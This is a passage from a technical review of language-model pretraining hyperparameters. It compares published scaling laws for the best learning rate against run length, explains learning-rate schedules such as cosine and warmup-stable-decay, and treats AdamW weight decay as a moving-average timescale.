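The power laws also predicted the best learning rates for longer runs. A law fitted to the 50-million-parameter model's runs of up to 100 billion tokens came within about 15% of the best rates at 200, 400 and 800 billion tokens. The rate for 100 billion tokens would have been about 3.5 times too high at 800 billion. In the same test on the 125-million-parameter model, the predicted rate at 400 billion tokens was a third too high.

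For models of at least 760 million parameters, Bjorck and colleagues fitted one law to size and run length together:

η* ≈ 0.00155 · N^−0.23 · D^−0.32

with N and D in billions. In the hundredfold scale-up from the first section, this gives about 0.00059 for the small run and 0.00017 for the large one, 3.5 times lower. The tenfold increase in tokens accounts for a factor of 2.1 and the larger model for the rest. The formula has no term for batch size, so these figures apply to batches of about 0.5 million tokens.

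The law predicted the best learning rates well for a 7-billion-parameter model that was left out of the fit and had the architecture of Meta's Llama 1. However, these runs used a batch of 4 million tokens, eight times the size used in the other runs. By the square-root rule, the larger batch alone should have raised the best rate by a factor of 2.8, so the agreement may be partly luck.

A separate power law, fitted to Llama runs of up to 100 billion tokens, gave a best learning rate of 0.000115 for the 1 trillion tokens that Meta used. Meta trained at 0.0003, about 2.6 times as high. Bjorck and colleagues estimate that the higher rate raised the loss by at most 0.027. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, lowering the loss by 0.027 at this scale would take about 80% more compute.

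µP did not remove the trend. They put the 50-million-parameter model into µP and trained it on 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens, and the best rate still fell.

### Run length or the amount of new text

A longer run usually brings both more updates and more text that the model hasn't seen, and either could lower the best learning rate. To separate these effects, Bjorck and colleagues trained the 50-million-parameter model for one, two and four passes over the same 25 billion tokens. The best rate fell with each increase, and the slope matched the one from runs on fresh text, so the trend depends on the length of the run rather than the number of unique tokens.

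The experiment used one small model and at most four passes over the data. A single pass gives that model 500 tokens per parameter, and the model is far too small to memorize the text, so a second pass is probably almost as useful as new text. The experiment doesn't cover a large model trained repeatedly on a scarce dataset, where memorization could change the best settings.

It also leaves open whether the cause is the number of tokens or the number of steps, because the two grow together at a fixed batch size. In a side experiment with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch size raised the best learning rate but left the slope about the same. That comparison used only two token budgets for the larger batch.

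### The square-root rule for longer runs

In December 2025, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed that if a run becomes κ times longer at the same batch size, the peak learning rate should fall by a factor of √κ. When they divided the best rate from their shortest run by √κ for each longer run, the results almost exactly matched the best rates they measured.

As in the argument behind the batch-size rule, a weight's random movement over S steps has a variance of Sη², and its drift is proportional to Sη/σ, where σ is the size of the gradient noise. Sη² acts as the time span of the random process that training follows.

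Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that a longer run should keep this time span fixed and use its extra tokens to lower the noise. With κ times as many steps, Sη² stays constant only if η falls by a factor of √κ. The drift then grows by a factor of κ/√κ = √κ, while the random movement stays the same. They describe this as reducing the signal-to-noise ratio, but the ratio rises in their equation. In their simulations, lowering the noise while holding everything else constant consistently gave better results.

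The table compares ways of using four times as many tokens.

| Change | Random movement (variance) | Drift | Total weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the steps, all settings copied | 4× | 4× | 4× |
| Four times the steps, η and λ halved | 1× | 2× | 1× |
| Four times the batch, same steps, all settings copied | 1× | 2× | 1× |

The last two rows match, so the idea can be tested without changing the learning rate. If the reasoning is right, a run that gets its extra tokens only from a larger batch should have the same best learning rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried this and found near-perfect transfer. In the hundredfold scale-up, this is the option with a batch ten times larger and the same 40,000 steps. Apart from the correction for model size, the old learning rate should still be right, even though each gradient is much less noisy.

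Besides changing the learning rate, the full rule divides the weight decay λ by √κ, multiplies ε by √κ, and divides 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ so that Adam's averages cover the same share of the run. For a run four times longer, β₁ = 0.9 becomes 0.975.

The rule is expected to fail at large batch sizes, where noise no longer dominates. It was tested only with a cosine schedule, and a schedule whose shape changes with run length might need a different peak rate.

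Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained one family of models with corrections for width and depth only, and another with the run-length rule as well. The loss law fitted to the second family had a lower floor, which is the predicted loss with unlimited model size and data. This is what one would expect if copied settings become worse as runs get longer. The penalty would grow with D, so the loss curve would flatten too early and the fitted floor would be too high.

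The size of the benefit is hard to judge. No run in the fit reached the floor, and such fits estimate it imprecisely. Schaipp's, for example, gave an implausible value of about zero. The second family also had different weight decay and averaging constants, so the learning rate may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### How far the estimates differ

Two studies from 2026 found that the best learning rate falls more slowly with training length than under the square-root rule. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) studied a type of transformer that rescales its weights to a fixed length before every step. The best rate fell roughly as the step count to the power −1/3, both for one model trained for longer and for a series of growing models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The runs used no weight decay, so the trend can't be just a side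 effect of applying the same weight decay over more steps.

The other study comes from OpenEuroLLM, a European project that develops open language models. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, with batches from about 65,000 to 4 million tokens. For each model and token budget, they fitted a curved surface to the loss across learning rates and batch sizes and used it to find the best learning rate at each batch size. At a batch size and model size typical of the study, that rate fell as D^−0.24. When they let the batch size change too, the best rate rose slightly with D, because longer runs favor larger batches.

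| Study | Exponent on D or steps | Fall for a run 100 times longer | New rate if the old one was 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | −0.50 | 10× | 0.00010 |
| Shigida and colleagues | −0.33 | 4.6× | 0.00022 |
| Bjorck and colleagues, larger models | −0.32 | 4.4× | 0.00023 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | −0.24 | 3.0× | 0.00033 |

Extending these results to a hundredfold increase in training tokens requires extrapolation. Ajroldi and colleagues tested token budgets spanning a factor of 50. Bjorck and colleagues tested a 32-fold range for their two smallest models, but only a four- to eightfold range for models with at least 760 million parameters.

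The disagreement has a fairly small effect on the loss. For the 350-million-parameter model at 100 billion tokens, the losses that Bjorck and colleagues report imply that a learning rate off by a factor of 2 adds about 0.007 to the loss, and one off by a factor of 3.3, the gap between the top and bottom rows, adds about 0.02. Their loss curve for Llama was about twice as steep. A developer who uses an exponent of 1/3 is within a factor of 2.2 of both extremes, which could add about 0.01 to 0.02 to the loss. Copying the old rate unchanged would leave it 3 to 10 times too high, which on the same curves would add from 0.02 to well over 0.05.

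Some of the differences probably come from how each group set weight decay and the learning rate schedule. Bjorck and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1 throughout, but the rule from Mlodozeniec and colleagues lowers it along with the learning rate. Ajroldi and colleagues held the learning rate constant for most of each run and decayed it only over the last fifth, while the other three groups used a cosine schedule.

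Other differences look like real contradictions. Bjorck and colleagues found the steepest trends in their smallest models, but the fit by Ajroldi and colleagues gives steeper trends for larger models, with an exponent of about −0.33 for a model four times larger than typical. The two also differ on batch size. In the OpenEuroLLM fit, the exponent weakens to about −0.13 when the batch is four times larger and strengthens to about −0.36 when it is four times smaller. Ajroldi and colleagues suggest that a long run with a large batch still has few steps, so it needs large updates. The test with the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed no such effect, but a single doubling of the batch would be unlikely to reveal it.

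Results conflict most for runs with a fixed number of steps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate stays the same when batch size B and token count D grow together. In the OpenEuroLLM fit, the best rate grows as B^0.80 and falls as D^−0.24, so making both ten times larger should raise it more than threefold. Some of the OpenEuroLLM batches were large enough that noise may no longer dominate, which could explain part of the disagreement, but neither group has tested the other's schedule.

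When the batch size stays fixed, an exponent near 1/3 is the most sensible default, because two independent measurements agree on it and it lies between the other two estimates. The exponent depends on the setup, so a developer who can do trial runs at three or more lengths should fit it directly.

### Why theory expects a lower rate

Simple models of training also predict that the best learning rate falls as training gets longer, and they help explain why. In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Li and colleagues whose batch-size sweeps Schaipp refitted) studied a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights. Ranked from strongest to weakest, the features decline in strength as a power law. The training data contain random errors that no model can predict, with variance σ² (σ here measures these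 errors, not the gradient noise). Training uses plain SGD and sees each example once.

With a constant learning rate, the loss above its floor is, up to constant factors,

M^(−sb) + (ηS)^(−s) + (η/B)·σ²

where M is the number of features in the model, S the number of steps and B the batch size. The exponent b sets how quickly the features weaken, and s sets how easy the target is to learn with them. The first term is the loss from a model that is too small. The second is what the model has not learned yet, and it shrinks as the total distance ηS grows. The third is the loss from noise, which a high learning rate keeps feeding into the weights.

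In a short run, the second term is large and a high rate is worth its noise. In a long run, the weights can travel far enough at a lower rate, so less noise is the better deal. Writing γ for η/B and using D = B × S, the last two terms become (γD)^(−s) + γσ². Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives s·γ^(−s−1)·D^(−s) = σ², and therefore

γ* ∝ D^(−s/(s+1))

An s of 1/2 gives an exponent of −1/3, and an s of 1 gives −1/2. Both main empirical values fit, but this is weak support because any exponent between 0 and −1 corresponds to some value of s. A real test would require measuring s independently.

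The formula makes the stricter prediction that, at the best learning rate, the part of the loss that depends on D falls with the same exponent as the rate itself. In the OpenEuroLLM data, the best rate fell as D^−0.24 and the data term of a Chinchilla-type fit fell as D^−0.25. The match is suggestive but may be a coincidence, since Ajroldi and colleagues found that the Chinchilla form fitted their data poorly.

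Li and colleagues also derived the best rate when a developer divides a fixed compute budget C between model size and data:

γ* ∝ C^(−sb/(1 + (s+1)b))

For example, with s = 1/2 and b = 2, the best learning rate falls as C^−1/4, the model grows as C^1/4 and the data grows as C^3/4. The theory requires b to be greater than 1, so data always accounts for more than half of the growth. But in measurements on language models, the split is about half and half.

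In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) got closer to that split. They analyzed a similar problem in which the best model size grows as C^1/2 over a large range of conditions. However, their training data contained no random errors, and they kept the learning rate constant instead of adjusting it to the budget. They note that with random errors, extra compute eventually stops helping. This limit comes from the third term in the formula above, which does not shrink with longer training unless the learning rate falls. Natural text is always partly unpredictable, so a language model's gradients stay noisy even when its predictions are good.

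The setup behind these results differs from real transformer training in several ways. The features are fixed, while a transformer learns its own. The optimizer is SGD, for which only the ratio η/B matters, so the best learning rate grows in proportion to the batch size. Under Adam, it grows roughly as the square root of the batch size, and the exponent on D could also change. The loss is squared error rather than the cross-entropy used for language models, and there is no weight decay.

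The theory's most important simplification is probably its constant learning rate. A decaying rate removes much of the accumulated noise near the end of a run, which should weaken the case for a lower peak. The language-model experiments all used some form of decay, and the best peak rate still fell as runs got longer, so the theory gives a plausible mechanism but doesn't establish the exponent. Li and colleagues fit their general formula to the loss curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, but this tests the shape of the curves, not how the best learning rate depends on D. Shigida and colleagues list a theoretical explanation of the 1/3 exponent as an open problem.

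## Learning rate schedules and how the end of training is handled

The best peak learning rate depends on how the rate falls afterwards. The schedule also affects how much compute a scaling study needs, because with some schedules a single run can provide results for many training lengths.

### The common schedules

Nearly every schedule opens with a warmup. After that, let η be the peak rate, s the current step and S the total number of steps. Leaving out the warmup, the three main schedules are:

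Cosine: η(s) = η · [f + (1 − f) · (1 + cos(πs/S))/2]

Linear: η(s) = η · (1 − s/S)

Warmup-stable-decay: η(s) = η until step (1 − c)·S, then η · (S − s)/(c·S)

f is the final rate as a share of the peak, usually 0.1 for language models, and c is the share of the run spent decaying, usually 0.1 to 0.2. Linear decay is warmup-stable-decay with c = 1. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) named warmup-stable-decay in *MiniCPM*, and other researchers call the same shape trapezoidal. The table shows the rate as a percentage of the peak.

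| Point in the run | Cosine to 10% | Linear | Warmup-stable-decay, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91 | 80 | 100 |
| 50% | 55 | 50 | 100 |
| 80% | 19 | 20 | 100 |
| 90% | 12 | 10 | 50 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the run | 55 | 50 | 90 |

### One long run for many budgets

In the cosine and linear formulas, the rate at every step depends on S, so the developer has to choose the length of the run before it starts. Hu and colleagues trained a 36-million-parameter model on 20 to 80 tokens per parameter and, like the Chinchilla team, found that the best cosine schedule for each training length was the one that ended at that length. A study with four training lengths therefore needs four separate runs for each model size.

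Extending a finished cosine run doesn't work well. The final learning rate is too low for much further progress, and raising it again makes the loss spike, after which training recovers slowly.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule doesn't depend on S until the decay begins. A developer can train one model at a constant rate, save checkpoints, and later run a short decay from each one. Each decayed copy can be used in place of a complete run of the same total length, while the main run continues from the undecayed checkpoint.

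Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, estimated what this would have saved on the Chinchilla models. If each model size needs results at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter, separate cosine runs use 10 + 15 + 20 + 25 = 70 tokens per parameter. One run to 25, plus a decay lasting 10% of each of the three shorter lengths, uses 25 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 29.5, or 42% as much. They estimated that the whole suite would have taken 2.36 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³, also 42%.

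The decayed copies seem to be about as good as cosine runs. Hägele and colleagues found that tuned versions of the two schedules matched almost perfectly on a 210-million-parameter model at several training lengths. At 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the average score on common benchmarks was 46.26 for cosine and 46.20 for a linear decay over the last 20% of training. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model only in one short run, where the losses also matched.

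The decay can be short. Hu and colleagues got the best results when it took 10% of the tokens, while 2.5% was too little. In Hägele and colleagues' experiments the benefit leveled off at around 20%, though on a 200,000-step run a 5% decay nearly matched a cosine schedule. In that run the learning rate decayed as 1 − √x, where x is the completed fraction of the decay, so it fell steeply at first and then flattened. This shape beat linear decay by a margin that grew with the length of the run.

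Every branch inherits the same peak learning rate and batch size, although the best values of both change with run length. Hu and colleagues used the method on six model sizes with six decays each and concluded that the compute-optimal ratio was 192 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's ratio of about 20. Their longest decays started at 60 tokens per parameter, so the estimate lies well outside the range they measured and is weak evidence against the Chinchilla ratio.

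Developers also use the decay phase to change the training data. Hu and colleagues decayed a 2.4-billion-parameter model twice from the same checkpoint, once on ordinary pretraining text and once with high-quality and instruction data mixed in. Both copies then received the same short instruction training. The copy trained on the mixture scored 50.9 on MMLU, compared with 44.6 for the other copy, and 42.3 on grade-school math problems, compared with 27.7. When a developer changes the data and the learning rate together, a drop in the published loss curve can't be attributed to the rate alone.

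### Why lowering the rate lowers the loss

During the constant phase the loss falls slowly, and when the decay begins it drops sharply. The usual explanation is that large steps keep the weights bouncing around a good point, and small steps let them settle. A single weight is enough to show the size of the effect. Let θ be its distance from the best value, let the loss be ½hθ², where h is the curvature, and let each gradient be hθ plus random noise of variance σ². With plain SGD at a constant rate, each step shrinks the existing variance of θ by a fraction of about 2ηh and adds η²σ². The two balance when the variance is ησ²/(2h), and the average extra loss is then

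½h · ησ²/(2h) = ησ²/4

Halving the rate halves this extra loss, whatever the curvature. But the loss takes on the order of 1/(ηh) steps to settle to the new level, which is slow when the curvature is small. A high rate therefore helps early in the run, when the weights have far to go, but adds loss at the end. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same term, summed over all the weights, for SGD on a general quadratic loss.

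Several measurements on language models are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues found that the largest weight changes per step tracked the learning rate. The weights moved a lot before the decay, when the loss hardly improved, and much less during it, when the loss fell quickly. Successive gradients also mostly pointed in similar directions once the decay began. Hägele and colleagues interpolated linearly between the weights from before and after a decay and found that the loss fell smoothly along the way, so the decay seems to move the model toward the bottom of a valley it was already in.

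The best evidence that learning rate decay lowers the loss by reducing noise comes from experiments that reduce the noise in other ways. When Hägele and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights over windows of 500 steps or more, the loss fell substantially, though it stayed above that of the decayed model. Raising the batch size from 2 million to 4 million tokens partway through one MiniCPM run also lowered the loss.

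The drop in loss lags behind the drop in learning rate. In *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024) lowered the learning rate and then raised it again, and the loss kept falling for some steps after the rate began to rise. The lag was longer when the rate had fallen faster. This is roughly consistent with the weights needing time to settle.

### What convex optimization theory predicts

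*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares schedules using a bound that Defazio and colleagues proved in 2023. The bound applies to SGD on convex (bowl-shaped) functions and limits how far the loss at the last step can be from the minimum. It is the sum of two terms. The first is R²/(2U), where R is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and U is the sum of the learning rates over the run. The second measures noise. It grows with the learning rate and the gradient size G, and is larger for schedules that keep the learning rate high near the end.

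For each schedule, the peak rate that minimizes the bound follows directly. Working it out for 100,000 steps without a warmup gives these values:

| Schedule | Bound on the final gap, in units of RG/√S | Best peak rate, relative to linear decay |
|---|---|---|
| Linear to zero | 2.00 | 1 |
| Cosine to zero | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| Warmup-stable-decay, last 20% | 2.16 | 0.51 |
| Constant | 3.62 | 0.28 |

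The first three bounds have the same constants at any training length, while the constant schedule's bound grows slowly with the logarithm of S. For all three decaying schedules, the best peak learning rate falls as 1/√S. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reached the same square-root rule by a different argument.

The predictions are surprisingly accurate for AdamW. The theory predicts that the best peak rate for warmup-stable-decay is about half of cosine's, which matches what Hägele and colleagues had measured. Schaipp and colleagues then trained a 124-million-parameter model for 50,000 steps with decays of different lengths. As predicted, the best rate for a full linear decay was about twice that for a 20% decay, and the full decay reached a lower final loss (2.9535 against 2.9660). The bound also reproduces the sudden drop in loss, provided the gradients don't shrink toward zero during training.

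Nobody has explained why a theory for SGD on convex functions should describe AdamW on a neural network, whose loss is not convex. The bound is a worst case, so it is better for ranking schedules and comparing their best learning rates than for predicting a loss. Linear decay has a small advantage, but like cosine it requires the training length to be fixed in advance.

### Predicting the whole loss curve

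Another approach is to fit a formula that takes the entire schedule as input. Tissue and colleagues proposed one with a term for the summed learning rate and a term for the amount of decay. Luo and colleagues refined the idea into the multi-power law:

L(t) = L₀ + A · U(t)^(−α) − B · Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) · [1 − (1 + C · ηₖ^(−γ) · Uₖ(t))^(−β)]

U(t) is the sum of the learning rates up to step t, including the warmup, and Uₖ(t) is the sum from step k to step t. The other letters are fitted constants, so B and C here are not batch size and compute. The first two terms give the loss of a constant-rate run with the same sum of learning rates. The last term is the reduction in loss from decaying the rate. Each cut, from ηₖ₋₁ to ηₖ, lowers the loss gradually as training continues, and the total reduction is eventually proportional to the size of the cut.

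Luo and colleagues fitted the law to three runs per model size, each at most 24,000 steps long, and tested it on schedules not used in the fit, including runs of 72,000 steps. For models of 25 to 400 million parameters, the average error along the loss curve was 0.004 to 0.005, compared with 0.005 to 0.007 for the earlier law from Tissue and colleagues. The errors of Luo's law are smaller than many of the gaps between well and badly tuned runs, so it is accurate enough to choose between schedules.

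They then searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. The schedule they found held the learning rate constant for a while and then decayed it, much like warmup-stable-decay. On a 400-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, it slightly beat both cosine and tuned versions of warmup-stable-decay.

This seems to conflict with the convex theory, in which linear decay from the start is best. The difference is probably due to the peak rate, which Luo and colleagues kept fixed but which is tuned separately for each schedule in the theory. When Schaipp and colleagues fixed the peak in their simulations, the best decay could also be shorter than the whole run. A higher peak goes with a longer decay, so a developer should tune the two together. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise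 reports that the best share of the run to spend decaying depends on the peak rate. It also reports that this share transfers from smaller models to larger ones, so a developer can tune it on a small model.

### The best short schedule is not the start of the best long one

Mlodozeniec and colleagues searched for the best schedule by brute force. They divided training into 16 intervals of 77 million tokens and allowed five learning rates, from 0.0015 down to about 0.00004, each 2.5 times smaller than the last. After each interval, the rate could only stay the same or fall. They tested 4,842 of the 4,845 possible schedules and picked the best for each of five training lengths.

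The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. A short run has to lower its rate early to finish with a low loss, but a longer run loses progress if it does the same. Choosing the best rate one interval at a time therefore doesn't produce a good long schedule. The whole search covered only about 1.2 billion tokens. With thousands of candidates, which schedule came out best at each length is also partly luck, so the general pattern is more reliable than the individual shapes.

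Warmup-stable-decay avoids most of this problem by resuming from a checkpoint saved before the decay, but the longer run should still have used a lower learning rate. Schaipp and colleagues measured the effect by tuning a 50,000-step run, whose best rate was about 0.001, and extending it from its checkpoint at step 40,000. In theory, the rate should then drop to 0.525 times its old value for a run twice as long and to 0.375 times for a run four times as long. Compared with keeping the old rate, this lowered the loss by about 0.01, an improvement that would otherwise take 6 to 7% more training. That is little extra training compared with doing a separate run for each length.

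### Whether the best settings move after decay

Researchers disagree about whether constant-rate runs have the same best settings as decayed ones. If they do, researchers could skip the decays and read the loss at every budget from a single curve.

Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether decaying the learning rate at the end of training changes the best learning rate and batch size. Their models learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. They swept both settings on models with 25 and 85 million parameters, with and without a decay over the last 20% of the run. The best values were largely unchanged, and the decay lowered the loss by a constant 2.45%. The same percentage also fitted their runs with 3 and 10 billion parameters, although they had to estimate what the loss would have been without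 the decay. They used constant learning rates for almost all of the 510 runs behind their scaling laws.

Ajroldi and colleagues tested the claim on ordinary language models, comparing the loss before and after a 20% decay across their whole grid of settings. The best learning rate was consistently higher after the decay, by up to a factor of four. The true shift may be larger, because the best rate before the decay was always 0.00025, the lowest value on their grid. Decay helped more at higher learning rates, with smaller batches, in longer runs and for larger models.

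The results of Ajroldi and colleagues are more convincing for ordinary language models. In the one-weight example, a higher rate leaves more noise for the decay to remove, so the best rate should be higher with decay. In the convex theory, the best rate at 100,000 steps with a 20% decay is about 1.9 times the best constant rate. Porian and colleagues also found that decay helped more as compute grew, whereas a gain fixed at 2.45% of the loss shrinks as the loss falls.

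The diffusion results may still be right for diffusion models, whose gradients have extra noise from the random corruption of the text. But one result suggests that leaving out the decay affected the optimum. Von Rütte and colleagues found that the best batch size grows as D^0.82, compared with exponents of 0.38 to 0.69 in the studies described earlier. Without a decay, a longer run can reduce noise only through a lower learning rate or a larger batch, which would push the exponent up. The different training task could equally explain the higher exponent.

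A sweep without decay is therefore likely to pick a learning rate that is too low. In Bjorck and colleagues' measurements of a 350-million-parameter model, a rate four times too low adds roughly 0.03 to the loss. The sweep would also lead to underestimates of what larger models and longer runs can achieve, since those gain the most from decay.

Ajroldi and colleagues attribute 78.6% of their compute to the decays, which makes skipping them tempting, but the usual saving may be smaller. For one configuration trained to 300 billion tokens, with 20% decays at all nine of their budgets, a simple count puts the decays at about 40% of the tokens, so their figure presumably includes other computation.

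A compromise that takes less compute is to use constant-rate runs only to discard clearly bad settings, and then decay the best few. Decay shifts the best learning rate upward, so the shortlist should include rates two to four times higher than the apparent best. Decaying over 10% of the run instead of 20% would halve the compute for each branch, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that little would be lost.

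## Weight decay

In AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, so any rule that lowers the learning rate η for a wider model or a longer run also weakens the decay, unless the developer raises the decay coefficient λ to compensate. Studies agree that the best λ rises with the batch size and falls as a run gets longer, but they disagree about how far it falls and whether to change λ, η or both.

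Weight decay began as a way to stop networks from memorizing their training data. Memorization is a smaller worry for large language models, which usually see each text about once. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026), the main benefits of weight decay today are stable training and a lower final loss.

### Weights as a moving average of updates

Write u for the Adam update, m̂/(√v̂ + ε). One step of AdamW is then

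θₜ = (1 − ηλ)·θₜ₋₁ − η·uₜ

An exponential moving average y of a series x follows

yₜ = (1 − a)·yₜ₋₁ + a·xₜ

With learning rate η, weight decay λ and Adam's normalized update uₜ, AdamW sets the weights to wₜ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ₋₁ − ηuₜ. This matches the formula for an exponential moving average, yₜ = (1 − a)yₜ₋₁ + axₜ, if a = ηλ and xₜ = −uₜ/λ. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, concluded that AdamW's weights are a moving average of recent updates. An update from k steps ago counts about e^(−kηλ) times as much as the newest one, so the average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps.

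Together with η, λ therefore sets the length of the averaging window. It also sets the size of the weights, because the quantity being averaged is u/λ and u has a size of about 1. Wang and Aitchison checked the effect on weight size by training an image classifier, ResNet-18, with λ from 0.001 to 1 while keeping ηλ fixed. The average size of the final weights was roughly proportional to 1/λ.

Dividing the window by the number of steps, S = D/B, gives the AdamW timescale as a fraction of the run:

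τ = B/(ηλD)

In the first section's 40,000-step run, the window was 10,000 steps, so τ is 0.25.

The window lengthens as the learning rate decays, so papers usually quote τ at the peak rate. In Bergsma and colleagues' schedule, η averages half its peak, so decay multiplies the initial weights by about e^(−1/(2τ)) over the whole run. This leaves 61% of each initial weight at τ = 1, about 10% at τ = 0.22 and less than 0.1% at τ = 0.07. Bergsma and colleagues calculated that two runs with the same schedule shape and the same τ give each part of the training data the same influence on the final weights, even if one run takes ten times as many steps.

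The moving-average view has limits because the updates being averaged depend on the current weights, so changing λ also changes later updates. Wang and Aitchison proved an exact result only for networks whose output stays the same when all their weights are multiplied by a constant. In such a network, two runs follow the same path, apart from the overall scale of the weights, if they have the same ηλ at every step, the same ratio of initial learning rate to initialization scale, and a matching ε.

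Real networks meet that condition only in part, usually because of the output layer and the gains in normalization layers. Wang and Aitchison found that runs of a standard ResNet-18 with the same window τ but different learning rates behaved differently. The curves coincided only after they normalized the output, gave the gains their own fixed learning rate and tied the initialization scale to η. So in an ordinary network, η still matters after τ is fixed.

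### A window that covers a fixed share of the data

If the window is what matters, its best length might be a fixed share of the training data at any scale. Wang and Aitchison tested this by training ResNet-18 and a vision transformer for 100 passes over subsets of a downscaled ImageNet, ranging from 80 images in each of 1,000 classes to the full 1.28 million images. The best λ fell sharply as the dataset grew, while the best window, measured in passes over the data, was far more stable. A 124-million-parameter language model showed the same pattern when trained for about four passes on a quarter, a half and all of the OpenWebText collection. If the best window is a fixed share of the data, λ should fall as 1/D at a fixed learning rate and batch size, where D is the amount of training data.

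The same reasoning gives a rule for scaling λ with width. µP lowers the hidden learning rate as 1/n, where n is the width, so the window grows in proportion to n if λ is fixed. Wang and Aitchison therefore raised λ in proportion to n. In 8-layer language models of width 256, 512 and 1,024, the best base value of λ was then the same at every width. In ResNet-18, the best base learning rate under µP changed with width when λ was fixed, and scaling λ largely corrected this.

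The language-model evidence for the fixed share is limited. The amount of data varied by only a factor of four, with one random seed per setting. The values of λ were a factor of two apart, so if the best τ had halved over that range of data, it would have moved by only one grid point.

### A window that shrinks when a model is overtrained

Bergsma and colleagues did find such a decline. They trained models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter, in a single pass over the data. They set the learning rate with µP, choosing the base rate by random search over 350 configurations of a 39-million-parameter model. They then swept λ by factors of two for most combinations of model size, token count and batch size. For each model size and token count, they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of τ and took the τ at its lowest point.

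The effect of batch size was as the moving-average view predicts. For a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the best τ was stable from 63 to 2,016 sequences per batch, so the best λ grew in proportion to batch size. The best τ drifted once the batch exceeded the critical size.

When η was tuned instead, it did not rise as fast as the batch size. Above a certain learning rate, the loss spiked and training never recovered. The table compares the two approaches with a default of λ = 0.1 and the µP learning rate.

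| Sequences per batch | Default loss | η tuned, λ = 0.1 | λ tuned, η from µP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 252 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 1,008 | 2.599 | 2.597 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 2.649 | 2.625 | 2.637 |
| 4,032 | 2.755 | 2.754 | 2.733 |
| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

Tuning λ gave a lower loss than tuning η at six of the eight batch sizes tested. Up to 1,008 sequences, the gain was at most 0.005, equivalent to roughly 4% of compute at this scale. For comparison, the standard deviation between random seeds was just under 0.003 in a smaller model. Tuning λ was clearly better only at 4,032 and 8,064 sequences, well past the critical batch size, where few developers would choose to train. At 2,016 sequences, tuning η gave a loss 0.012 lower. The evidence for adjusting λ first is therefore stronger for stability than for loss.

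The same holds for longer runs. A 111-million-parameter model trained on 200 tokens per parameter reached a loss of 2.810 with default settings, 2.808 with η tuned and 2.805 with λ tuned, all within about two standard deviations of one another.

Across model sizes and run lengths, the best τ followed a power law in tokens per parameter:

τ ≈ 1.084 · (D/N)^(−0.527)

The fit has an R² of 0.975, and the exponent stayed between about −0.53 and −0.51 in most refits on random subsets of the points. The best window is about the whole run at one token per parameter, 22% of the run at 20 tokens per parameter, and 3% at 1,000. Bergsma and colleagues then checked the law on four settings left out of the fit, including a 3.3-billion-parameter model at 30 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1,000 times the compute of the smallest run. The best τ there was close to the prediction. This is good evidence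 that the law holds over a large increase in scale, although some of the four points lay inside the fitted range of tokens per parameter.

The window shrinks only as a share of the run. In tokens its length is τD, and if one rounds the constant to 1 and the exponent to −1/2, this comes to √(ND). The law for the best weight decay then has a simple form:

λ ≈ B/(η·√(ND))

Training compute C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a given batch size and learning rate, the best weight decay λ therefore depends on C and hardly at all on how a developer divides that compute between parameters and tokens.

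These results all give the best λ for a learning rate that µP has already fixed. Bergsma and colleagues say they lacked the compute to sweep every combination of η and λ, so lowering both might still work better on long runs.

### A worked example, and the rival rule

Take a model with 10 billion parameters, batches of 2 million tokens and a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. With 200 billion training tokens, it gets 20 tokens per parameter, and the fitted law gives τ = 0.224. The best weight decay is then

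λ = 2 × 10⁶ / (3 × 10⁻⁴ × 2 × 10¹¹ × 0.224) ≈ 0.15

With 2 trillion tokens, the ratio rises to 200, τ falls to 0.066 and the best λ is about 0.05. This is a large extrapolation, because the longer run uses 60 times the compute of the 3.3-billion-parameter test.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues' rival rule, Complete(d)P, multiplies both η and λ by the square root of the change in B/D. The product ηλ then changes in proportion to B/D, so τ = B/(ηλD) stays constant. When width grows, λ rises as η falls, as in Wang and Aitchison's rule. When depth grows, τ stays constant if the block multiplier is 1/L. If the multiplier is 1/√L, the hidden learning rate falls with depth while λ does not, so τ rises.

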